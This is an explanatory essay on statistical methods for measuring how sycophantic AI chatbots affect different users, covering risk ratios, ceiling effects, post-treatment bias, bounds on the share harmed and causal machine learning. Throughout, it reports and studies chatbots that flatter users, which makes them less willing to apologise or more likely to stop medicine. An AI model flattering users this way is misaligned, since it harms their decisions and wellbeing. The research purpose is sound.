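When the aim is to prevent harm, the risk difference is the measure that matters. If a developer can give 1,000 users the comparison model instead of the sycophantic one, 20 fewer people will stop taking their medicine if those users come from group A, and 100 fewer if they come from group B. The risk ratio is larger in group A, so a developer who went by the ratios would choose group A and prevent a fifth as much harm.

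Real data can produce the same conflict. VanderWeele and Knol use figures on asbestos and lung cancer:

| Group | Cases per 10,000 without asbestos | Cases per 10,000 with asbestos | Risk ratio | Extra cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smokers | 11 | 67 | 6.1 | 56 |
| Smokers | 95 | 450 | 4.7 | 355 |

Asbestos multiplies the risk of cancer more for non-smokers, but removing it from the homes of 10,000 smokers would prevent over six times as many cancers as removing it from the homes of 10,000 non-smokers. Comparing the number of cases is enough only if each case is equally bad in both groups. If stopping a medicine were fatal in the group with fewer cases and only unpleasant in the other, the difference in severity could outweigh the difference in numbers.

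### Whether ratios carry over better

The main argument for ratios is that they can help predict risk in new populations. Experimenters usually recruit fairly healthy volunteers, whereas a regulator may want to know about people whose baseline risk is ten times as high. If the ratio stays the same across populations, the regulator can multiply the new group's baseline risk by it. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends this procedure, as Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) note in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*.

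Assuming a constant risk ratio sometimes works well. Colnet and colleagues use data in which blood pressure drugs cut strokes over five years from 15 to 9 per 1,000 among people at mild risk, and from 200 to 120 per 1,000 among people at moderate risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups. Someone who had studied only the mild-risk group and assumed a constant risk difference would have predicted that the drugs prevent 6 strokes per 1,000 in the moderate-risk group, when they prevent 80.

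But a constant ratio is an assumption, and other measures could be constant instead. Suppose researchers have studied only group A, where the risk rose from 2% to 4%, and want to predict how sycophancy would affect people with a baseline risk of 20%.

| What they assume stays constant | Predicted risk with the sycophantic model |
| --- | --- |
| Risk difference | 22% |
| Risk ratio | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 34% |

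The true figure in group B was 30%, so all three predictions are wrong. For people with a baseline risk of 60%, a constant risk ratio would predict an impossible risk of 120%.

The evidence that ratios vary less than differences is inconclusive. In a survey of 125 medical meta-analyses, cited by VanderWeele and Knol, the effect varied detectably between studies in 47% of cases when measured as a risk difference and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio. VanderWeele and Knol doubt that this settles the matter, because a test may detect variation more easily on one scale. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, likewise note that such tests should be expected to report variation more often for differences. There are also theoretical arguments for ratios, but *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (Wang, 2022) shows that they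 establish a different mathematical property, not that ratios stay constant.

Researchers also have more than one ratio to choose from. Huitfeldt and colleagues revive a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps that when an exposure raises the risk of a bad outcome, researchers should compare the chances of avoiding it. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as a model. Suppose one pull of the trigger kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived the year. In a group where nobody would have died, the risk of death rises from 0% to 17%. In a group where 40% would have died anyway, it rises from 40% to 50%. The risk difference is larger in the first group, but the chance of survival falls by a sixth in both.

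In the medicine example, the chance of continuing with the medicine falls from 98% to 96% in group A, a relative drop of 2%, and from 80% to 70% in group B, a relative drop of 12.5%. Group B is therefore more affected by this measure, the opposite of the result from the other two ratios.

Huitfeldt and colleagues show that Sheps's ratio is stable under two strong assumptions. The exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone, and whatever makes a person react to it is unrelated to the causes of their baseline risk. Both assumptions are doubtful for sycophancy, because reassurance may help some users, and an illness that raises the baseline risk may also make a person easier to sway.

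Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over from one population to another. Researchers need to adjust only for traits that modify the difference, whereas with other measures they usually have to adjust for every trait that predicts the outcome and is more common in one of the two. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, their result holds only over a limited range of baseline risks.

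The case for ratios is therefore weaker than medical practice suggests, and it applies to prediction, not to choosing whom to protect. A regulator who uses a ratio to predict the risk in a new group still has to convert the result into a risk difference to see how many people a safeguard would help. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting results on both scales and, where possible, giving the risks themselves. Readers can calculate any of these measures from the four percentages for groups A and B.

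### Ratings that cannot go any higher

Rating scales cause a related problem because they have a maximum. Suppose the sycophantic model would raise everyone's conviction by 2 points if the scale didn't stop at 7. People who would give a 3 after talking with the comparison model give a 5. People who would give a 6 can only give a 7, so their measured effect is 1 point. An analyst would report that people who are already more convinced are half as susceptible, even though the scale's maximum produced the entire difference.

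In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model raised participants' ratings of how far they were in the right by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which the researchers report as a 25% increase. The mean rating with the comparison model was therefore about 4.2, so a typical participant's rating had plenty of room to rise. The researchers also asked participants to recall ambiguous conflicts so that their beliefs could shift. This makes a ceiling effect less of a concern for the average result, but the experiment also provides less evidence about people who start out certain that they are right. Those people matter because models may agree most with users who reject disagreement.

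The 25% depends on the number the scale starts from. If the same seven options were numbered 0 to 6, the mean with the comparison model would be about 3.2 and the same shift would be a 33% increase. Ratios of ratings therefore mean little. Differences are safer, but they treat a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 6 to 7, and people may not use the scale that way.

The bottom of a scale causes the same problem for outcomes that sycophancy lowers. A participant who already has no intention of apologising can't report being less willing. Researchers can check whether answers cluster at either end of the scale, or add an outcome with a wider range, such as how long someone takes to contact the other person. A ceiling can't explain effects with opposite signs in different groups, because it can shrink a positive effect to zero but can't make it negative.

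### Traits measured after the conversation

Researchers might reasonably suspect that sycophancy has more effect on people who trust the chatbot. If they test this by asking participants after the conversation how much they trusted it, and then comparing the effect on those who did and those who didn't, they can find a large difference where none exists.

Suppose a sycophantic model and a comparison model that criticises the user each talk with 100 confident and 100 doubtful people. After talking with the comparison model, confident people give a rating of 5 and doubtful people give a 3. The sycophantic model raises everybody's rating by 1 point. All the doubtful people trust the comparison model, because they suspected they were at fault, but none of the confident people do. All the confident people and half of the doubtful people trust the sycophantic model.

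| Trust reported afterwards | Comparison model | Sycophantic model | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted it | 100 doubtful people, mean 3 | 100 confident and 50 doubtful people, mean 5.33 | +2.33 |
| Did not trust it | 100 confident people, mean 5 | 50 doubtful people, mean 4 | −1 |

The true effect is 1 point for every person in the table, but an analyst reading it would conclude that flattery strongly sways trusting users and makes sceptical ones humbler. The coin toss made the two groups of 200 alike, but sorting people by an answer that the model had influenced made the groups within each row different. The row for trusting users compares doubtful people with a mostly confident group.

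Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, produced the same distortion with real participants. They showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a Colorado judge and told a randomly chosen half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. They then split participants by how close they felt to the judge politically, using a rating of her views they gave after reading the biography. The apparent effect was +0.26 among people who felt close to her and −0.46 among the rest, both highly significant.

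The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing of it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing of it. The analysis compared these two groups.

Trust in a chatbot can be distorted in the same way, since Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the sycophantic model more. The same applies to how objective participants thought the model was, which their analysis includes and which participants can report only after the conversation has begun. Excluding people from the analysis can cause a similar problem. If users who dislike criticism abandon the franker chatbot halfway through and the researchers discard unfinished conversations, the remaining users in the two groups are no longer alike.

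Experienced researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 of them controlled for a variable the experiment could have affected or used one to select people. Equal average trust in both groups doesn't rule out the problem, because a model can raise trust in some people and lower it in others. Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring possible modifiers before the experiment begins. For example, a participant's general trust in AI can be an effect modifier if it is recorded before the first message, but trust in the particular model, reported afterwards, is an outcome.

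Asking beforehand can also distort the results, because someone who has just answered ten questions about loneliness may be thinking about it when the chatbot offers praise, and may respond differently. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that, without further assumptions, neither asking before treatment nor asking after it can establish even which group the treatment affects more. The danger may be smaller in practice. Blackwell and colleagues cite two recent comparisons in which the timing of the questions made little difference to the results, though one of those studies warns against generalising.

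Researchers can reduce the risk by asking about traits in a separate survey days or weeks earlier. This works for lasting traits but badly for states, which may pass before the chat begins. For states, researchers can randomly assign participants to answer the questions before or after the conversation, then use both sets of answers to narrow the range of possible effects.

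## The share of users harmed

Besides the average effect in each group, a regulator may want to know how many individuals the sycophantic model made worse off, and which ones. An experiment that assigns each person to one model, once, can't answer either question, no matter how many people take part. But it can set limits on the number. For a yes-or-no outcome, those limits follow from the percentage of people who had the outcome with each model.

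### Limits from two percentages

In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, read a chatbot's reply and wrote a message to the other person. An exploratory analysis found that 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Reddit users had blamed the person in each dispute, so suppose that apologising was right. ("Apologising" here includes admitting fault.)

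Each participant then belongs to one of four types. The last two columns show two mixtures of types that would each produce exactly these results.

| Type | Apologises after comparison model | Apologises after sycophantic model | Share if fewest made worse | Share if most made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always apologises | Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Never apologises | No | No | 25% | 0% |
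| Made worse | Yes | No | 25% | 50% |
| Made better | No | Yes | 0% | 25% |

To derive these limits, let h be the share of people made worse and b the share made better. The 75% is the share who would apologise either way plus h, and the 50% is that same share plus b, so h − b = 25%. Since b can't be negative, h is at least 25%. Everyone made worse is among the 50% who don't apologise after the sycophantic reply, so h is at most 50%, and b is therefore between 0% and 25%.

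In general, if a share p₀ does the right thing after the comparison model and p₁ after the sycophantic one:

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger sample would measure the 75% and the 50% more precisely, but the share of users made worse could still be anywhere from 25% to 50%. The comparison model's replies expressed disapproval of the user, so "made worse" means worse than after criticism.

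The experiment can't identify which people the sycophantic reply affected either. Someone who wrote an unapologetic message after that reply either was made worse or would never have apologised. Such people make up half of the sycophantic group, so the reply changed the behaviour of between half and all of those who wrote unapologetic messages. Psychiatrists face the same problem. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) point out in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that seeing some patients do better than others on a drug encourages the assumption that the drug's effect differs between them. Some of those patients might have recovered anyway.

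Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls h the "fraction negatively affected" and proves that data of this kind determine it exactly only when people with the same recorded traits would all have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. The concentrated population described earlier meets this condition because everyone in it would give the same rating after using the comparison model, but real participants vary too much to meet it.

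Similar limits exist for ratings. Suppose 60% of people rate themselves at 4 or below after using the comparison model, but only 35% do after using the sycophantic one. Then the sycophantic model must have raised the ratings of at least 25% of people. Researchers can try every cut-off on the scale and keep the one that gives the highest minimum. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (Lee, 2021) develops methods for estimating such limits, known as Makarov bounds, among people who share given traits.

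### Narrowing the range

Information about participants can narrow the range. Suppose half the letter-writers are agreeable and half are not, and the two groups have the following results.

| Group | Apologise after comparison model | Apologise after sycophantic model | Least share made worse | Greatest share made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | 95% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| Not agreeable | 55% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
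| Everyone | 75% | 50% | 25% | 40% |

The overall rates are still 75% and 50%, but the upper limit has fallen from 50% to 40%. Only 25% of agreeable people fail to apologise after the sycophantic reply, so the reply can have made at most 25% of them worse. This fact could not be used in the calculation that ignored agreeableness.

Kallus gives the general formulas. If p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the two rates among people with traits x, the limits are averages over everyone's traits:

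lowest h = E[max(p₀(X) − p₁(X), 0)]

highest h = E[min(p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X))]

He proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow. A trait can lower the upper limit without being an effect modifier. If agreeable people had gone from 95% to 70% and the others from 55% to 30%, the effect would be 25 points in both groups, but the upper limit would still fall to 42.5%. A trait can raise the lower limit only if the effect has opposite signs in different groups. If agreeable people had dropped from 95% to 35% while the others rose from 55% to 65%, at least 30% of all participants would have been harmed.

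Kallus applied the method to a French trial of job counselling. Moving unemployed people from a private counselling service to a public one would slightly raise their average chance of finding work within six months. The overall rates alone were consistent with the move harming nobody. But when he accounted for participants' traits, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero, even allowing for sampling error. The move would therefore leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it.

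### The worst-affected few per cent

The share harmed counts a slight harm and a ruinous one equally. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, studies a measure that reflects severity: the average effect on the worst-affected fraction α of the population, such as the worst-affected 10%. Let δ be a person's individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), with the outcome scored so that higher is better. The measure, which comes from finance and goes by the name of conditional value at risk (CVaR), is:

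CVaR_α(δ) = max over β of { β + E[min(δ − β, 0)] / α }

The β that gives the maximum is the cut-off between the worst-affected fraction of users and everyone else, and the formula then gives the average effect below that cut-off. Unlike the average effect across all users, this measure distinguishes the even population from the concentrated one. The sycophantic model raised the ratings of the worst-affected tenth by 0.5 points in the even population and by 5 points in the concentrated one.

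Unfortunately, it depends on individual effects that nobody observes. Kallus illustrates this with outcomes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both arms. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is then

average effect − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between people's two potential outcomes. If the average effect is zero and ρ is 1, nobody is affected at all. If ρ is 0, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The data from the two arms look identical in both cases.

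Group averages do provide a limit:

CVaR_α(δ) ≤ CVaR_α(τ(X))

The worst-affected 10% of individuals do at least as badly, on average, as the 10% whose traits predict the worst effects. In the earlier example, lonely people made up half the sample, and their ratings rose by 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 for everyone else. The worst-affected half of individuals must therefore have shifted by at least 1.5 points on average. The true figure could be higher, depending on how much the effect varies among people with the same traits, and τ(x) alone does not limit that variation.

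For a yes-or-no outcome, the measure adds little to h. If d is the average effect, so that d = −0.25 for the letters, Kallus's formula becomes:

CVaR_α(δ) = max{ −1, −h/α, 1 − (1 − d)/α }

At least 25% of the letter-writers were made worse off, so the average for the worst-affected tenth is −1, the lowest possible value. For the worst-affected half, it is between −0.5 and −1. This average is more useful for outcomes with many levels, such as how much money a person loses.

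### Comparing the spread of outcomes

If the sycophantic model raised everyone's rating by the same amount, the ratings in the two arms would be equally spread out. Some researchers therefore compare the variances of the two arms to look for differences in effect without having to guess which traits matter. The variances are related like this:

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(δ) + 2 Cov(Y(0), δ)

Var(δ) measures how much the effect differs between people. If the variances of the two arms differ, the last two terms can't both be zero, so the effect must vary. The effect can also vary when the variances are equal, because a negative covariance term can cancel Var(δ).

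Suppose half the participants would give a 3 after using the comparison model and half would give a 5. After using the sycophantic model, half would give a 4 and half a 6. The sycophantic model may raise everyone's answer by 1, or it may raise the 3s to 6 and lower the 5s to 4. In both cases, the variance is 1 in each arm.

Research on antidepressants shows how much this ambiguity can matter. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) combined 169 trials with 58,687 patients. The drugs improved depression scores by about 2 points more than a placebo on average, and the standard deviation of the change was within about 2% of the placebo group's. If a patient's response to placebo is unrelated to the drug's effect on that patient, the standard deviation of individual effects is at most 1.5 points. If the two have a perfect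 negative correlation, it could be as high as 15.5. The researchers think large differences in the drug's effect between patients are unlikely, because the patients who would improve least on placebo would have to benefit much more from the drug.

For sycophancy, a negative correlation is more plausible. People who would blame themselves after talking with a critical model can shift the most when a sycophantic model tells them they were right. Sycophancy could then make ratings more alike while affecting some people far more than others. Assumptions about this correlation can reverse a conclusion. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) describes an analysis of 17,202 patients in schizophrenia trials, which found that responses varied less on antipsychotic drugs than on placebo. The analysts had assumed that drug and placebo effects were positively correlated. When they found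 evidence of a negative correlation and reanalysed the same patients, responses varied more on the drugs.

Unequal variances can also mislead. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) examined a trial of online therapy for depression in which 210 people completed the four-month follow-up. The variance of depression scores was 31% lower in the therapy group, with a margin of error from 53% lower to no difference. This fits the trial's earlier finding that therapy helped severely depressed people most. But scores can't fall below zero, which may have reduced the variance in the therapy group, and the top of a rating scale might have the same effect in a study of sycophancy. Differences in how fully people take part can change the variance too. Mills and colleagues recommend pooling trials, because a single trial has to be very large to detect a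 difference in variance.

For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the two variances adds no information beyond the two rates, because each variance is p(1 − p), where p is the rate.

### Assigning the same person repeatedly

Researchers can estimate effects on individuals by randomly assigning each person to a model many times. Suppose Maria discusses eight quarrels with a chatbot over several months, four with each of the two models, in random order. The difference between her mean ratings for the two models estimates the average effect on her across quarrels of that kind, but not the effect of any one conversation.

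Having each user try each model once would not be enough. Maria might rate herself higher after the sycophantic model because that week's quarrel really was her sister's fault. *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that a trial in which each patient takes two treatments once can't separate differences in how patients respond to the treatments from other variation. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, patients therefore take four blood pressure drugs one at a time and then repeat two of them, so researchers can check whether a patient who did better on one drug does so again.

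Even with repeated conversations, estimates for one person are imprecise. If Maria's ratings vary from quarrel to quarrel with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of her estimated effect is 1.5 × √(2/n), where n is the number of conversations with each model. With four conversations per model, this is about 1.1 points. Reducing it to 0.5 would take 18 conversations per model, or 36 quarrels in total.

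Other people's results can improve the estimate for one person. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes combining a patient's estimate with the average for other patients, giving the patient's data more weight as they accumulate. Suppose Maria's eight conversations suggest an effect of 3 points, the average effect across people is 1, and true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 1. Her data then get a weight of about 0.47, and the best estimate for her is about 1.9. A set of such trials can also show how much people differ, even when each estimate is rough.

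*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes close to this design. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, and for each decision the researchers randomly assigned the participant to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The researchers report averages. An estimate for any one person would be very noisy, because the ten decisions were spread over three conditions and ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger.

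Repeated assignment works best when the effect of one treatment disappears before the next begins. *Response heterogeneity* warns that this assumption may not be reasonable for psychological therapies, and it is doubtful for conversations that change beliefs. Suppose the sycophantic model raises Maria's rating from 3 to 5, and half of the increase lasts until her next conversation. If the two models alternate, she gives a 5 after the sycophantic model and a 4 after the comparison model, so the effect on her appears to be 1 point when it is really 2. Alternation would therefore make people look less susceptible the longer the effect of flattery lasts. Choosing the model by coin toss before every conversation removes this bias on average if the leftover effect adds to the next one, but not if earlier conversations change how she reacts to later ones, for example because she notices that one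 chatbot praises everything she does.

Several experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots have lasting effects:

- In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people whose chatbot had addressed a misconception they held still believed it less two months later than people who had had a neutral conversation.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that part of the change in belief after a debunking conversation carried forward to a later survey. The conversation concerned one assassination, but the change was also linked to slightly weaker belief in other conspiracy theories, so switching topics may not prevent carry-over.
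- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people talk with the same chatbot every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the users. Their mood and certainty after each session did not build up in this way.

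Longer gaps and unrelated topics may reduce carry-over, but some outcomes can't be repeated. Maria can rate eight quarrels, but if she resigns from her job or breaks with her sister for good after the first conversation, researchers can't return her to where she started and try the other model.

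## Estimating differences in effect: interaction terms and causal machine learning

An experiment that assigns each person to one model can't reveal the effect on any individual, but it can show how the average effect varies with traits that researchers recorded beforehand. The simplest method is a regression with an interaction term:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX

Y is the rating a person gives after the conversation. T is 1 if the coin toss assigned the person to the sycophantic model and 0 if it assigned them to the comparison model. X is the trait, coded for instance as 1 for lonely people and 0 for everyone else. Software finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the ratings most closely.

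In the earlier example, the sycophantic model raised the mean rating from 4 to 5.5 among lonely people and from 4 to 4.5 among the others. The regression would give a = 4, b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = 1. The effect on people who aren't lonely is b, the effect on lonely people is b + d, and d is therefore the difference between the two effects:

d = τ(lonely) − τ(not lonely) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Stubbornness predicted ratings without changing the effect, so c would be 2 and d would be 0. Despite its name, the interaction term measures effect modification, so it can show that a trait is a marker of susceptibility but not that the trait causes it.

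With a yes-or-no trait, this regression assumes little beyond random assignment, because its four numbers reproduce four group means. If X is a loneliness score, the regression also assumes that the effect changes by the same amount, d, with every extra point. If sycophancy affected moderately lonely people most, d could be close to zero even though the effect depended heavily on loneliness. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes two competing theories about a programme to change how pupils think about intelligence. One predicted the largest effect in schools with middling results, and the other predicted that the effect would shrink steadily as results improved. A straight line can't represent the first pattern, so researchers need to add a curved term or divide the score into bands.

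### Why two p-values do not test a difference

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing the effect in each group separately and finding it significant in only one does not show that sycophancy affects the two groups differently, as the invented results below illustrate.

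| | Estimated effect | Standard error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Not lonely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Difference (d) | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The effect is significant among lonely people and not among the others, but the two estimates are so close that chance could easily explain the gap. Only the last row tests the difference between the groups. Its standard error is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, compared with 0.2 for each group. The opposite mistake is to assume that the effect is the same size in both groups because it is significant in both, when it could be three times as large in one.

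Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, correctly tested for a difference in effects in two trials of a system that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy failure. In the second trial, 894 people wrote with the system about a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated. The estimated effects on attitudes and on how close the risk felt were all larger among people who knew less about the subject. But the tests supported this difference only in the comparison with unrelated writing, not with the expert's story.

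### Searching through many traits

A trial that records 20 traits has 20 interactions to test, and 190 more if pairs of traits matter. Testing all of them will produce false differences by chance. Researchers can avoid this by naming a few traits in advance, but Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that this discards much of the data collected. Causal machine learning searches all the traits using one group of participants, then checks what it finds using another.

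One of these methods is the causal tree of Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, combine many such trees into a causal forest, as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of participants and divide it into a splitting half and an estimating half.
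2. In the splitting half, try dividing people at different values of each trait. Estimate the effect on each side of every division, and keep the division for which the estimated effects vary most across people.
3. Divide the resulting groups in the same way until another division would leave too few people from either arm. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
4. Sort the estimating half into these leaves according to their traits. In each leaf, subtract the mean rating of people who used the comparison model from that of people who used the sycophantic one.
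5. Repeat the process with hundreds or thousands of new subsamples. To estimate the effect for someone with Maria's traits, find her leaf in every tree and average the estimates.

In step 2, dividing people by loneliness would give effects of 1.5 and 0.5, while dividing them by stubbornness would give an effect of 1 in both groups, so the algorithm would split on loneliness. An ordinary tree, which predicts ratings instead of effects, would split on stubbornness, because stubborn people's ratings are 2 points higher with either model.

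Athey and Imbens also penalise divisions that make the estimates too noisy. Their algorithm looks for the tree with the highest value of

mean of τ̂(Xᵢ)² − (2/N) × Σ (S₁²/p + S₀²/(1 − p))

The hat on τ marks an estimate, N is the number of people in the splitting half, and p is the share assigned to the sycophantic model. S₁² and S₀² are the variances of ratings within a leaf for the sycophantic and comparison models, and the sum runs over all leaves. The first part grows as the effects in different leaves differ more. The second grows with every added leaf, so a split is worthwhile only if it reveals a sizeable difference in effect or makes ratings within the leaves much more alike.

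Steps 2 and 4 use separate people to avoid bias, which Athey and Imbens call "honest" estimation. If the algorithm picks the largest of many noisy differences, that difference is probably large partly by luck, and estimating it again from the same people repeats the luck. In simulations by Athey and Imbens, 90% confidence intervals from causal trees contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time when the trees reused the data, compared with about 90% when they used separate data. However, the trees that reused all 1,000 observations were more precise, with average squared errors 7% to 24% lower than those of trees that used 500 for each task. A forest recovers some of the lost precision because each participant helps choose the divisions in some trees and estimate the effects in others.

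A forest is also a way of finding people similar to Maria. Let αᵢ(x) be a weight that is larger the more often participant i shares a leaf with someone who has her traits x. The version that Athey and Wager describe then estimates

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Tᵢ − p) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Tᵢ − p)²

The term m̂(Xᵢ) is the rating that a separate forest predicts from participant i's traits, leaving out which model they used. Subtracting it removes differences between people, such as stubbornness, that would otherwise add noise. If a fair coin toss assigns the model, p is 0.5. Without random assignment, researchers have to estimate p for each person.

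Wager and Athey prove that, under certain conditions, a forest's estimates approach the true τ(x) as the sample grows and that researchers can calculate valid confidence intervals for them. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that the proof covers only a small number of traits, and that with many traits no method is guaranteed to recover τ(x) without strong assumptions. They recommend treating any forest's output as a guess and testing which parts of it are correct.

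### Meta-learners and the doubly robust learner

Forests are not the only option. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, describe recipes that turn any method of predicting outcomes into a method of estimating effects:

- The S-learner trains a single predictor on everyone, with the assigned chatbot as one input among the traits. It predicts Maria's rating once for each chatbot and subtracts. If the assigned chatbot matters much less than the traits, the predictor may largely ignore it.
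- The T-learner trains one predictor on each arm and subtracts their predictions, μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x). When one arm is much smaller, its predictor has to be cruder, and the mismatch can look like a varying effect. Künzel and colleagues show this happening with an effect that is the same for everyone.
- The X-learner fills in each person's missing rating. If Maria used the sycophantic model and gave a 5, and the other arm's predictor gives 3.4 for someone like her, her imputed effect is 1.6. The X-learner then predicts these imputed effects from people's traits. It works well when the arms are very unequal, for example if a company tries a franker chatbot on 1% of its users.

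None of the three performed best in every simulation. Künzel and colleagues also applied them to two persuasion experiments, one on letters encouraging people to vote and one on doorstep conversations about prejudice, and found that the effect varied between people in both.

The doubly robust learner, which *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) analyses, also makes up an effect for each person, but corrects it with the rating the person actually gave:

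φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (T − π)/(π(1 − π)) × (Y − μ̂_T(X))

π is the chance of assignment to the sycophantic model, and μ̂_T is the prediction for the model the person used. If a fair coin decides assignment, the factor before the last bracket is 2 for people who used the sycophantic model and −2 for everyone else. If Maria used the sycophantic model and gave a 5.5, and the predictors give her 4.8 with that model and 3.6 with the comparison model, her φ is 1.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.6. This is far too noisy to be an estimate for her alone. But the average of φ over people with the same traits equals their true effect, even if the two predictors are poor. The researcher therefore regresses φ on traits among people whose data did not train the predictors.

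"Doubly robust" refers to a result about studies without random assignment, where π also has to be estimated. The extra error from estimation depends on the product of the errors in π and in the predicted outcomes, so it is small if either is small. In a randomised trial π is known and this extra error disappears, though bad predictions still make the estimates noisier.

### Checking a ranking of users

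All these methods predict different effects for different people, even when the true effect is the same for everyone. Athey and Wager trained a causal forest on data simulated from the schools programme, covering 10,391 pupils in 76 schools. The predicted effects clearly varied from pupil to pupil, but neither of two tests found significant evidence that the variation was real.

Chernozhukov and colleagues propose three checks. The researcher divides the participants in two at random, trains any method on one part to obtain a predicted effect S(X), and uses the other part to see whether S(X) is right. The first check, the best linear predictor test, is the interaction regression again, with the predicted effect in place of a trait:

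Y = α₀ + α₁B(X) + β₁(T − p) + β₂(T − p)(S(X) − S̄) + error

B(X) is a prediction of the rating with the comparison model, included to reduce noise, and S̄ is the mean predicted effect. The coefficient β₁ is the average effect, and

β₂ = Cov(τ(X), S(X)) / Var(S(X))

If β₂ is 1, the predictions are the right size on average. If it is 0.4, people predicted to shift by 1 point more than average shifted by 0.4 points more. It is 0 if the effect doesn't vary with the recorded traits or if the predictions are unrelated to how it varies. A β₂ clearly above zero therefore shows that effects differ and that the predictions partly identify who is affected more.

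For the second check, the researcher sorts the test participants by predicted effect into, say, five equal groups G₁ to G₅ and estimates the actual average effect in each:

γₖ = E[τ(X) | Gₖ]

If the ranking is good, these sorted group effects rise from γ₁ to γ₅, and γ₅ − γ₁ is the difference, in rating points, between the sycophantic model's effects on the top and bottom fifths. The third check compares the average traits of these two groups and might show that the most affected fifth are younger and lonelier.

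The results depend on which people are assigned to which part of the sample, so a researcher could keep redividing it until they get the answer they want. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many random divisions and report medians. To allow for the extra uncertainty, they double the median p-value and treat the median endpoints of the 95% confidence intervals as a 90% interval.

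Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid having to choose a number of groups. For any share u of people at the top of a ranking, they calculate how far the effect on those people exceeds the overall average:

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top share u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. A useless ranking gives 0 for every u. The rank-weighted average effect summarises the whole curve in one number, usually in one of two ways:

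AUTOC = ∫ TOC(u) du

Qini = ∫ u × TOC(u) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. AUTOC gives more weight to the very top of the ranking. The table applies both measures to perfect rankings of two populations from earlier examples. In the concentrated population, the sycophantic model moved a tenth of people by 5 points and the others not at all. In the second population, it moved the lonely half by 1.5 points each and the other half by 0.5.

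| Population | TOC, top 10% | TOC, top 50% | AUTOC | Qini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.225 |
| Half lonely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.125 |

A researcher who expects a small, badly affected minority would do better with AUTOC, which separates the two populations more sharply. In a real trial, individual effects can't be observed, so the researcher replaces them with noisy proxies such as φ.

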